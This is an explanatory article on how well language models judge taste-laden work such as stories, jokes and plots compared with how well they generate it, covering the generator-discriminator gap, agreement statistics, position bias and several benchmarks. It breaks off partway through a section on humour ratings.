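# When AI models judge worse than they generate in matters of taste

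## What does it mean for a model to judge worse than it generates, and how is it measured?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting what comes next. People use them to write stories, summaries, advertisements and computer code, and also to assess such work. A language model that scores or compares pieces of work is a *model judge*, and researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model). *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes it as the dominant way of evaluating language models. Using a model judge costs far less than paying human readers, and when a question has a known answer, anyone can check the judge against it.

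In a *taste-laden task*, people decide by preference which result is better, because no proof or test can settle questions such as which of two jokes about airports is funnier. Models now write well enough that readers often like the result, but the models' judgments of such work may agree poorly with those readers' judgments. This mismatch matters to anyone who lets a model choose which draft to publish. It also matters to researchers who hope to use other models to help supervise capable AI systems, because many of their plans assume that judging work is easier than producing it.

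A model can judge writing in two ways. *Scoring* gives each piece a number, such as 4 out of 5 for the ending of a story. *Pairwise comparison* asks which of two pieces is better. Human raters use both methods too. For *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three annotators each gave 100 pieces of model writing five ratings from 1 to 5. In a separate exercise, annotators compared 30 matched pairs on a five-step preference scale. Because only one annotator judged each pair, the comparisons cannot show how much two people would agree.

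A *zero-shot judge* is a general-purpose model given only an instruction to judge. To build a *reward model*, a developer collects thousands of cases in which people chose one of two chatbot replies, and trains a model to give the chosen reply the higher score. Either kind of judge can be used for *best-of-n*, in which a model writes n candidates, such as eight slogans for a bakery, and the judge picks one. If the model that wrote the candidates also picks among them, this is called *self-selection*. In *self-critique*, a model comments on its own draft, usually to revise it. For example, it might note that the second verse of a song repeats the first, and then write a new second verse.

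### What the gap can mean

The claim that a model judges worse than it generates can mean several things, and one of them can be true of a model when the others are not.

**Relative to people.** A model has a gap relative to people if it writes as well as they do but judges less well. Suppose readers like a model's stories as much as those of a group of amateur writers, but the amateurs are better at picking which stories by other authors readers preferred. The model then has this gap. In some settings, models already write at least as well as people. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared AI prose in the manner of 30 authors with prose by expert human writers, and favoured the AI on quality for 28 of the 30. Seven in eight of those judgments came from college-educated general readers, and the rest came from readers with graduate training in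 creative writing.

A single-item failure occurs when a model produces a good answer and then misjudges it. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li et al., 2023) starts from a simple check: ask a model a question, ask the same model whether its answer is correct, and count how often it says yes. A model can pass by approving its own mistakes, so the check measures consistency, not skill. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It defines a model as consistent if the answers it gives some probability to when writing are exactly those it accepts as valid when checking. This definition requires every answer to be either valid or invalid. A haiku can't be labelled that way, so in matters of taste a single-item failure can be detected only when people have read the piece and liked it, though the model that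 wrote it marked it down.

In practice, a model can use its judgment to choose among several drafts it has written. If readers like its choice no better than a draft picked at random, its judgment has not improved its writing. This interpretation requires neither a comparison with human judges nor a theory of what the model knows.

### From an expected advantage to a paradox

Researchers at first expected judging to be easier than generating. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, reasoned that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one, and compared this to the idea in computer science that checking a solution is easier than finding one. They trained models to summarise passages, predict whether people would find fault with a summary, and describe the fault. Alex Gray, a colleague at OpenAI, suggested the term "generator-discriminator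 gap" for how much better a model judges than it generates. The gap was positive in nearly every case, except where a model could not do the task at all.

A year later West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed the opposite relation. People normally have to understand a kind of work before they can produce it at an expert level. A generative model learns directly to reproduce expert work, and so, the argument ran, its ability to produce need not rest on an ability to understand. The hypothesis is a statement about models relative to people. Let g be performance at generating on a task t, u performance at understanding on the same task, and ε a margin large enough to matter. Then:

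g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

In words: take a person who generates as well as the model does, and that person will understand clearly better.

The paper's main test, called selective evaluation, used 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarisation, common sense and inference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 first wrote responses, which crowd workers judged for correctness. The models then had to pick the right response from a set that also included wrong ones. For comparison, crowd workers did the same multiple-choice task, and the datasets' human-written reference answers served as the human-generated responses. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model was better than people at generating but worse at choosing, and on 7 both models were. The models' accuracy at choosing depended heavily on how difficult the alternatives were. GPT-4 always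 found the right summary of a news article among obviously wrong ones, but found it only 19% of the time among subtly wrong ones, while people's accuracy stayed consistently high.

In another test, models answered questions about text they had generated. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who build a house and spend years sketching designs, then said the story mentions only one design. Across tasks, people answered these questions more accurately than the models did.

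These results give qualified support for a gap relative to people in models of 2023. West and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that people can answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly. For images, Midjourney drew the pictures and other systems, such as CLIP, did the choosing, so no single model did both. The image systems were more accurate at choosing than at generating, but they counted as support for the paradox because people chose better still. A gap relative to people can therefore exist even when judging is more accurate than generating. Every multiple-choice test had a right answer, so although the paper makes a gap in matters of taste plausible, it does not test for one.

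*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to models used as judges. Four models gave free-form answers to 905 trivia questions, and the researchers marked the answers by hand. Three of the models then acted as judges. Each wrote its own marking scheme and graded the answers without seeing the answer key.

| Judge | Own answers correct | Accuracy marking GPT-3.5 | Accuracy marking GPT-4 | Accuracy marking PaLM-2 | Accuracy marking Vicuna-13b |
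|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | – | 78% | 77% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 88% | – | 87% | 64% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 79% | 79% | – | 52% |

On average, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 marked less accurately than they answered, and PaLM-2 marked slightly more accurately. Even when a judge had answered a question correctly, it marked the other models' answers with only 80 to 90% accuracy, although knowing the answer should have been enough. The study also found a gap on single items, where a model failed to mark its own correct answer as correct. This happened with about 7.7% of GPT-4's correct answers, 18% of GPT-3.5's and about 4% of PaLM-2's. GPT-3.5's failures included many replies of "I don't know".

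Later work on questions with correct answers has found evidence both that the two skills are separate and that they are connected. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), where models search for faulty steps in chains of reasoning about sound recordings, most of the stronger critics were worse at finding errors in their own chains than in those of other models. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model compared pairs of answers by a smaller model, which had user feedback for only one answer in each pair. The large model chose the answer informed by feedback in 87.7% of pairs on queries where it could repair a faulty answer unaided, but in 72.2% on queries where it needed feedback to do so. It was worse at both generating and judging on the same queries, which suggests that the two abilities are not wholly separate.

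### Why the test of use is the most practical

The table also shows why it is unsafe to subtract a judging score from a writing score. A judging score depends on the quality of the answers as well as on the judge. By the hand marking, 88% of GPT-4's answers were correct, so a judge that marked every one "correct" would have scored about 88%, ten points higher than GPT-3.5 did as a judge. (The figure is approximate because the accuracy calculation left out replies of "I don't know" and some partly correct answers.) Guessing also gets almost no trivia questions right, but it gets about half of the judgments right when the choice is between "correct" and "incorrect".

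In matters of taste, generation and judgment are scored in different units. Readers might give a model's stories an average of 4.1 out of 5, and the same model might pick the readers' favourite in 64% of pairs, but these scores can't be compared directly. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that generating and discriminating are very different processes and that any common metric is a proxy. To get around this, it measures both skills by the quality of the finished work, which is the simplest form of the test of use.

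A model first produces several answers to each question, and the score of a randomly chosen one measures its generation. The model then picks the answer it judges best, and the score of that pick measures its discrimination. The difference between the two average scores shows how much the model's judgment improves on random choice. Jiang and colleagues ran 56 such experiments on mathematics problems, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and general instructions. In 54 of them, letting the model choose brought no statistically reliable gain. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4-turbo rose from 93.6% to 94.3%, and the chat version of LLaMA-2 70B fell from 42.5% to 36.6%. The strongest models did show small positive differences on nearly every task, and failing to detect a gain does not prove that there is none. The instruction-following task comes closest to taste, but GPT-4 assigned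 the scores there, so one model was judging another's choices.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, put the same quantity in general form. Let J(f) be the average quality of what a generator f produces. Let a verifier g score the outputs, and let f[w(û_g)] stand for the outputs after the procedure has dropped, or given less weight to, those with low scores. The generation-verification gap is then

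gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

and when f and g are the same model it measures self-selection. A positive gap here is good news, since it means that the model's judgment improves its output. With 128 answers to each mathematics question, the smallest models had gaps of zero or below for almost every way of asking for the verdict. For larger models the gap, as a share of the room left for improvement, grew with the computing power spent on training, at least when the model reasoned before it gave a score.

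This definition uses the true quality of each output, which only people can supply for matters of taste such as stories and jokes. It also depends on the drafts differing in quality. If all eight drafts of a toast are about equally good, even a perfect critic gains nothing by choosing, so we can't infer anything about the judge from a gap of zero. A fair experiment therefore also has people choose from the same drafts, to measure how much choosing well could gain. Saunders and colleagues point out that if the pick from two drafts is compared with one of the two at random, an arbitrary pick wins 50% of the time and a perfect one 75%, because half the time the pick is compared with itself.

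The positive gaps that Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 are compatible with the near-zero gaps that Jiang and colleagues found, because Saunders and colleagues trained their models to spot flawed answers, while Jiang and colleagues only prompted theirs. When a question has a definite answer, there are also substitutes for judgment. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap in the same way and obtains a positive one by majority vote, keeping the answer that a model gives most often. Majority vote doesn't work for fiction, because no two drafts of a story are the same. The paradox also doesn't hold for every kind of question. *UQ* (2025) reports that on hard questions with known answers, models' ability to check answers has grown faster than their ability to produce them. There were exceptions. For example, OpenAI's o3 was better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at checking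 answers but not at answering the questions.

### Testing a judge without an answer key

Matters of taste have no answer key, so researchers test a judge against labels from people. Experts label some datasets and paid crowd workers or ordinary readers label others, and this choice determines whose taste counts as right. The simplest statistic is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the item that people labelled as better. Random guessing would score about 50%. Because people disagree about summaries, stories and even research proposals, it makes sense to compare a judge's accuracy with *human agreement*, the share of cases in which two people reach the same verdict. The labellers in the 2022 study agreed with one another in around 75% of comparisons.

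Raw agreement can flatter a judge. Suppose two raters each answer "A" 90% of the time without reading anything. They will agree in 82% of cases. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the raters actually agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If the two raters above agreed on 85% of cases, their kappa would be only about 0.17. With two equally common verdicts, p_e is 50% and kappa is twice the agreement minus one, so 77% agreement gives a kappa of 0.54 and 60% gives 0.20. *Krippendorff's alpha* extends the idea to more than two raters and to numerical scores, where it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

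Norman and colleagues computed raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges, including leading models of April 2026. On MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot answers with expert preferences, a judge with 85% raw agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of this drop, since 85% agreement on two balanced verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, and including them in kappa probably explains most of the remaining difference. Comparing two published agreement rates therefore requires knowing how ties were handled in each.

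Other tests need no human labels. The most common one shows the judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that the order of two summaries cannot change which is better, so if the verdict flips with the order, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Four judges compared pairs of summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and had to name a winner. The summaries of each article were about equal in length. The best judge flipped on 24% of pairs and the worst on 53%, while random verdicts would flip on half. Because at least one of the two verdicts on a flipped pair is wrong, the worst judge erred in more than a quarter of its verdicts, whatever the true ranking was. The flips were not random, since in seven of eight combinations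 of judge and prompt layout, the judge tended to favour whichever summary stood next to the article.

This bias varies in strength between judges and settings. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also tested summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 samples, and on 794 of these it chose the second slot both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent verdicts on 142. Yet on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from an even split between the slots by only four percentage points. Low bias on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence of low bias on another. Getting the same verdict when a question is repeated in the same order is even weaker evidence, because a judge that always chose the first item would also repeat its verdicts. Two of the 21 judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, gave almost the same verdicts on every run but favoured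 one slot by 12 and 19 points.

A stable judge may still be unable to tell good writing from bad, which researchers can test with deliberately damaged text. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had judges compare very short stories with three kinds of alternative: the same words in random order, the first sentence alone, or an intact story for a different prompt. To pass, a judge had to prefer the original story to the scrambled words in at least 80% of pairs. The judges were two families of small open models (7 billion parameters), each tested at several stages of *post-training*, the process that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

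Every judge passed when asked which text was *better*, with scores from 88% to 100%. When asked which was *more creative*, both raw models passed and all five post-trained ones failed. Four of the five scored between 40% and 48%, mostly because they kept choosing the same slot. The fifth confidently chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suspect that this model took "creative" to mean "unusual". On the third kind of pair, the judges preferred the story that fitted the prompt in only 50 to 70% of cases, even when asked which was better. These are small models, and the result may not extend to large ones. A judge that fails this check is not assessing stories at all, but passing shows only that it can tell a story from incoherent text.

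### What imperfect raters do to the numbers

Human labels are themselves unreliable, and a judge's disagreement with them is partly the raters' doing. A hypothetical case shows how much. Two raters, Ana and Ben, compare the same pairs of stories. Assume that a shared taste exists, so that one story in each pair really is the better for their audience, and that each rater names it with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

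agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If they agree on 77% of pairs, then q is about 0.87, meaning each matches the shared taste on about 87% of pairs, more often than they match each other.

Now a model judge compares the same pairs and matches Ana's verdict 60% of the time. Let j be the probability that the judge matches the shared taste. The judge and Ana also agree when both are right or both are wrong:

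jq + (1 − j)(1 − q) = 0.60

With q at 0.87, j comes to about 0.64. Even a perfect judge would have matched Ana only 87% of the time, so the judge's 60% should be compared with 87%, not 100%. Correcting for noise in the labels raises the judge's score by only about four points, which still leaves it 23 points behind a single human rater.

Sampling error from a small set of pairs affects the result more than the correction does. With 100 pairs, the 60% has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way, and the judge's true rate could be anywhere from just above 50% to about 77%. Adding raters doesn't increase the number of pairs, but it does make the labels more accurate. Under the same assumptions, the majority verdict of three such raters matches the shared taste about 95% of the time.

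The calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If Ana and Ben both tend to favor the longer story, they will agree more often than their knowledge of the shared taste would explain, and q will be too high. A judge with the same bias will also look better than it is. The calculation also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose the raters always agree on half the pairs and agree only 54% of the time on the other half. Overall agreement is still 77%, but the average rater now matches the shared taste 82% of the time.

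The largest assumption is that a shared taste exists. Suppose readers never slip but have different tastes, with 87% preferring one story in each pair and 13% the other. Two readers drawn at random would again agree 77% of the time, so the agreement rate can't distinguish differing tastes from careless slips. But if tastes differ, the "shared taste" is only the majority's, and a judge that sides with the minority has made no mistake. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, doubt that the field should pursue one general benchmark of narrative quality, and recommend measuring individual attributes of a story instead. Raters may well find it easier to agree on whether a plot is coherent than on whether a story is good. Another remedy is to have the same readers compare the same pairs again some weeks later. Their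 settled tastes should stay the same between sittings, so changed choices would suggest careless slips.

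## How well do models judge prose?

Early studies of how well models judge prose seemed to conflict. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty et al., 2023) compared 12 short stories from the *New Yorker* with stories of similar length that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. Ten experts, including creative-writing teachers, literary agents and writers with a master's degree, put the 48 stories through 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending felt earned and whether the story avoided clichés. The *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the tests, Claude's 30%, GPT-4's 28% and GPT-3.5's 9%.

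Three experts tested each story and agreed only moderately on individual tests. Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, averaged 0.41. They agreed more closely on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69 (1 is perfect and 0 is none). When Chakrabarty and colleagues had models apply the same tests, the models' verdicts did not correlate positively with the experts'. Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel later set out to extend this finding in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024).

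*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) reported a more hopeful result. English teachers rated stories by people above stories by GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model, did too, while two less capable models showed no clear preference.

The two results are compatible because the studies tested different abilities. To match the teachers, ChatGPT only had to rate human writing above GPT-2's on average, whereas matching the experts required agreeing with them about each story. Later research has mostly confirmed that models are much better at comparing the average quality of groups of texts than at judging single texts.

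### Scoring one story at a time

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared readers with a model judge on 200 very short stories. People had posted 100 of the stories on Reddit in response to writing prompts, and five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had written 20 each. Readers and the judge rated every story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing who or what had written it. The judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had written none of the stories. It scored each quality in a separate request, so that a high score for fluency would not raise its score for originality.

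Readers rated the two groups similarly. The differences were statistically significant for only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail), and the AI stories scored higher on both. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story full marks on six of them, including originality and creativity.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories | Rank correlation between judge and readers, human stories |
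|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 0.23 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | 0.01 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | 0.31 |

The last column uses Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two raters rank stories. If there are no ties, tau is the share of story pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.23 then means they agree on about 62% of pairs, and a tau of 0.01 means they agree on about half. Elaboration had the highest correlation of the 11 qualities. It is also among the easiest to recognise from a text's surface features, since a longer and more detailed story will usually count as more elaborate.

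Part of the problem was that the judge used only a small part of the scale. It gave the human stories an average of 4.90 for creativity, so most must have tied at or near the top, and tied scores can't rank stories. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the judge's scores varied most on usefulness (how well the story answers its prompt), and even there their correlation with readers' scores was too weak to be statistically significant.

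The crowding of scores at the top also makes the judge's preference for AI stories hard to measure. On creativity, the judge scored the AI stories 0.10 points higher and readers scored them 0.11 points higher. Only the judge's difference was statistically significant, because its scores varied so little. On novelty, where its scores were less crowded, the judge put the AI stories 0.70 points ahead, compared with 0.15 for readers. The judge's preference is clear on several qualities, but the creativity scores alone would not establish it.

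The readers' scores also have weaknesses. The study had 115 readers and about 2.2 ratings per story, so even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with theirs at well below 1. Most readers were native Italian speakers who could read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so some readers probably read them in machine translation, which may have made the two groups of stories seem more alike.

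The study used only one judge. It shows that a capable, carefully prompted model can't be assumed to be a substitute for readers, but it can't show how common the preference for AI stories is. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite preference in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave 150 film plots by people an average score of 2.69 out of 5 and 150 by models an average of 2.02.

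Lu and colleagues nevertheless report that Claude could barely tell creative plots from uncreative ones. They labelled all the human plots creative and all the model plots uncreative, and counted a plot as approved if Claude gave it at least 4 for both logic and originality. Claude approved three human plots and no model plots, an accuracy of 51%. This result reflects Claude's severity more than its ability to see a difference. If its scores followed a bell curve with the averages and spreads they report, a random human plot would outscore a random model plot about 76% of the time. So Claude's scores can be fairly informative for comparing plots even when they look useless against a fixed threshold.

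### Choosing the better of two pieces

Pairwise comparison avoids both problems, since a judge that must pick a winner can't give everything a five or reject everything. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one such test, WritingPreferenceBench. It contains 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, ranging from fiction and poetry to speeches and product manuals. To test taste alone, Ying and colleagues tried to remove every other reason for preferring one text over the other.

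Twenty models each wrote five responses to every writing task. An automated filter discarded about 15% that had serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, or that ignored the task. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant good enough to publish. A pair of responses entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner, the scores differed by at least one point, and their lengths were not too different.

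These controls are looser than they sound. If none of three annotators calls a tie, two of them must agree, so the score gap removes most of the doubtful pairs. Length could also still hint at which text was preferred. In English, the standard deviation of length was about 1,800 for the preferred texts and 590 for the rejected ones, which could not happen if the texts in every pair were close in length.

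Ying and colleagues tested zero-shot judges and two types of reward model. The standard type outputs only a score, while the generative type writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Type of judge | Models tested | Average accuracy, both languages | Best accuracy in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 4 | 52.7% | 62.6% |
| Generative reward model | 3 | about 65% | 81.8% |
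| Zero-shot judge | 14 | 53.9% | 68.7% |

The paper's summary sets the 52.7% for standard reward models against 81.8% for generative ones, but the second figure is not an average. It belongs to one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, in English only. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two generative models scored between 50% and 63%. Averaging all three over both languages, as the paper does for the standard models, gives about 65%. (The 52.7% is also slightly doubtful, because two of the standard models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, probably through a copying error.)

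This weakens the paper's argument that judging taste requires explicit reasoning. The two weaker generative models also reason before they answer, and one of them is the same size as the best, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. In English, the best standard model did as well as the larger of the two. Reasoning did not reliably help the zero-shot judges either. In English, Claude Opus 4 scored 61.0% with reasoning turned on and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, a non-reasoning model, came first with 68.7%. Much of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's lead must come from something other than its reasoning.

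One judge matched the annotators' labels 82% of the time, which it could not have done if the labels were close to random. The other judges' low scores therefore reflect how they judge more than any unreliability in the labels.

Not all the zero-shot judges were guessing, even though their average was 53.9%. With 1,200 English pairs, the margin of error is about three points, so Doubao-1.5-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro (65.7%) were clearly better than chance. On the Chinese pairs, o3 scored 42.0%, which is clearly worse than chance, so it must have favoured some quality that the annotators disliked.

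Accuracy also seemed to depend heavily on genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% on English poetry and 35% on scripts. Those percentages appear to come from only 25 poems and 23 scripts, too few to measure one judge's accuracy reliably. However, 13 of the 14 zero-shot judges scored below 50% on the same scripts, which suggests that they shared a preference that the annotators didn't have.

### Newer judges on the same pairs

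*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, covers research reports and other long documents. The creative-writing portion consists of 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, so it tests newer models against the same labels, and any flaw in those labels affects both benchmarks.

The judges saw each pair in both orders, and their accuracy is the average over the two. They judged once without guidance and once with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The table also shows how often the verdict without a rubric changed when the order was reversed.

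| Judge | Accuracy | Accuracy with rubric | Pairs on which the verdict flipped | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 63.7% | 21% | about 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 60.7% | 16% | about 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 18% | about 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% | 43% | about 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 62% | about 72% |
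| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 11% | about 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 46% | about 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% | 79% | about 55% |

The last column follows from the others. A judge that flips on a pair is right once and wrong once, so it scores exactly 50% there. If f is the share of pairs on which it flips and a is its accuracy on the rest, then:

accuracy = 0.5f + (1 − f)a

Solving for *a* separates inconsistency from disagreement with the annotators. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flipped on 62% of pairs, more often than a judge answering at random would. When its verdict stayed the same after the reversal, it matched the annotators about 72% of the time, the highest rate in the table. Kimi-K2.6 flipped least, but its stable verdicts matched the annotators only about 57% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash could therefore be useful to someone who asks it twice and ignores the verdicts that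 flip, while Kimi-K2.6's main weakness is that its consistent preferences differ from the annotators'. GPT-5.2 had both weaknesses.

Rubrics made almost no difference overall, raising the average from 57.7% to 57.8%. GPT-5.2 gained between four and five points, and no other judge gained anything. With 263 pairs, the margin of error is about six points, so even that gain may be due to chance. GPT-5.2's 52.7% is also indistinguishable from guessing, though the best judge's 63.9% is better than guessing. Chhun and colleagues found in 2024 that giving judges the detailed guidelines written for human raters tended to lower their agreement with those raters. However, rubrics clearly helped on the research reports in LongJudgeBench. One explanation is that judges can use a rubric to check whether a report covers its topic, but can't get from it the taste needed to recognise an original story.

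### Where agreement is better

How closely models agree with readers also depends on which quality they are judging. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate 200 short literary texts in Persian, many of them a single sentence. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. The average correlation between the models' ratings and those of five human raters was about 0.40 for originality, but only 0.07 for attractiveness, meaning how appealing the text was to read.

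For the human raters, these two qualities tended to go together (correlation 0.56). The models partly recognised what people found original, but did little better than chance when asked directly what people would enjoy. For overall creativity, the average correlation was 0.34 on the human texts and 0.20 on GPT-3.5's. Models have seen far less Persian than English, so these figures may understate how well the same judges would do in English.

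Emotion was another weak point, with correlations of 0.20 on the human texts and 0.09 on GPT-3.5's. But the survey by Liu and colleagues describes research on the psychological depth of stories in which the correlation between models and people averaged 0.51 and reached 0.68 for empathy. So models can sometimes judge emotional writing, and a story of several hundred words gives them much more to work with than one sentence does.

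The best agreement reported for a recent leading model is on research ideas, not prose. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several model judges scored 72 ideas on qualities such as novelty and soundness. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, about the same as the experts' correlation with one another (0.57). Stronger judges agreed more with the experts, and the small model Qwen3.8-27B had a correlation of 0.43. Stronger models were not reliably better on the creative-writing pairs, where GPT-5.2 ranked near the bottom and a model with 32 billion parameters ranked first. None of the prose studies above used a judge as recent as GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may have improved at judging prose too.

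### Why models can rank systems but not single texts

The study by Chhun and colleagues shows most clearly that a model can be poor at comparing individual stories but good at comparing the systems that wrote them. They used 1,056 short stories by people and by older story-writing systems, which human raters had scored on six qualities, including coherence and surprise. The best of four model judges was a small open model, StableBeluga-13B. On single stories, its average correlation with the human scores was only 0.25 (Kendall's tau). When the researchers averaged the scores of each system's stories and compared the resulting rankings, the correlation rose to 0.70, almost as high as the 0.73 between individual human raters and the human average. Ignoring ties, the judge agreed with people on about 62% of pairs of stories and 85% of pairs of systems.

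Averaging explains the difference. Suppose a reader's score for a story is S + h, where S is the general quality of the system that wrote it and h is everything else, including how this story differs from the system's usual work. The judge's score is S + j. Assume that h and j have nothing to do with each other, that S has a variance of 1 across systems, and that h and j each have a variance of 3. The ordinary correlation between reader and judge on single stories is then

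1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25

If both average their scores over n stories from each system, the variance of h and j shrinks to 3/n, while S stays the same. With 100 stories per system, the correlation between the averages is

1 / (1 + 3/100) ≈ 0.97

The judge in this example ranks systems almost perfectly but cannot tell a system's good stories from its bad ones. Its correlation of 0.25 on single stories comes entirely from giving higher scores to stories from better systems. Real judges can presumably tell a system's good and bad stories apart to some extent, but a correlation computed over stories from many systems can't measure how well.

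Part of the 0.69 correlation between the human experts in *Art or Artifice?* must also come from the large gap between the *New Yorker* stories and GPT-3.5's. The 72 research ideas in *InsightPro* came from six systems, so GPT-6 Astra's 0.59 may partly reflect differences between those systems.

Averaging removes only errors that vary from story to story. If a judge adds half a point to everything written in a certain style, averaging over a thousand stories will not remove it, and the wrong ranking will look more certain. Tutone and colleagues' judge would rank the AI models' stories above the human ones for novelty with high confidence, though readers found no clear difference. Rankings of systems are most reliable when the systems share a style, or when their quality differs by more than any likely bias.

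Chhun and colleagues tested their judges on stories from sources that differed widely in quality. StableBeluga-13B gave average ratings of 1.49 to the weakest system they discuss, 2.63 to GPT-2 and 3.42 to people. The same judge rated five newer models between 3.84 and 4.08, and the researchers concluded that such models write short stories at least as well as people. The judge's success with the older systems is weak support for that conclusion, because the newer models are much closer to one another and a general preference for the style of modern AI would produce the same scores.

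Someone deciding which of two models to use for fiction can therefore learn something from hundreds of verdicts, even if each one is unreliable. Best-of-n is harder because all the drafts come from the same model, so S is the same for each and the judge must rely entirely on its ability to tell that model's better work from its worse. Tutone and colleagues' judge gave all 100 AI stories the same mark for creativity, so its scores would not have helped choose among them.

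## How well do models judge jokes, names and visual designs?

The evidence on jokes gives little support to the idea that models have trouble judging prose because of its length. A model might misjudge a long story because it loses track of the plot, but a joke or a name has little to lose track of, so length would be a likely cause if models judged these short works well. The evidence also shows that people agree about humour far more in some settings than in others.

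### Judges that find almost everything funny

Oogiri is a Japanese comedy game in which players answer a prompt with a funny line. Asked for a taxi driver who has "awakened", one player offered to make the traffic jam disappear. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took 200 prompts from two websites where people vote on the answers. For each prompt, it collected three human answers: the one with the most votes, an average one and the one with the fewest. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each added an answer. Two more answers served as controls, one deliberately serious and one a popular answer to a different prompt.

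Four native Japanese speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4 on overall funniness and five other qualities. The three models then rated the same answers on the same scales. The table gives the average scores for funniness.

| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
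| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| Written by GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| Written by Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 | 2.83 |
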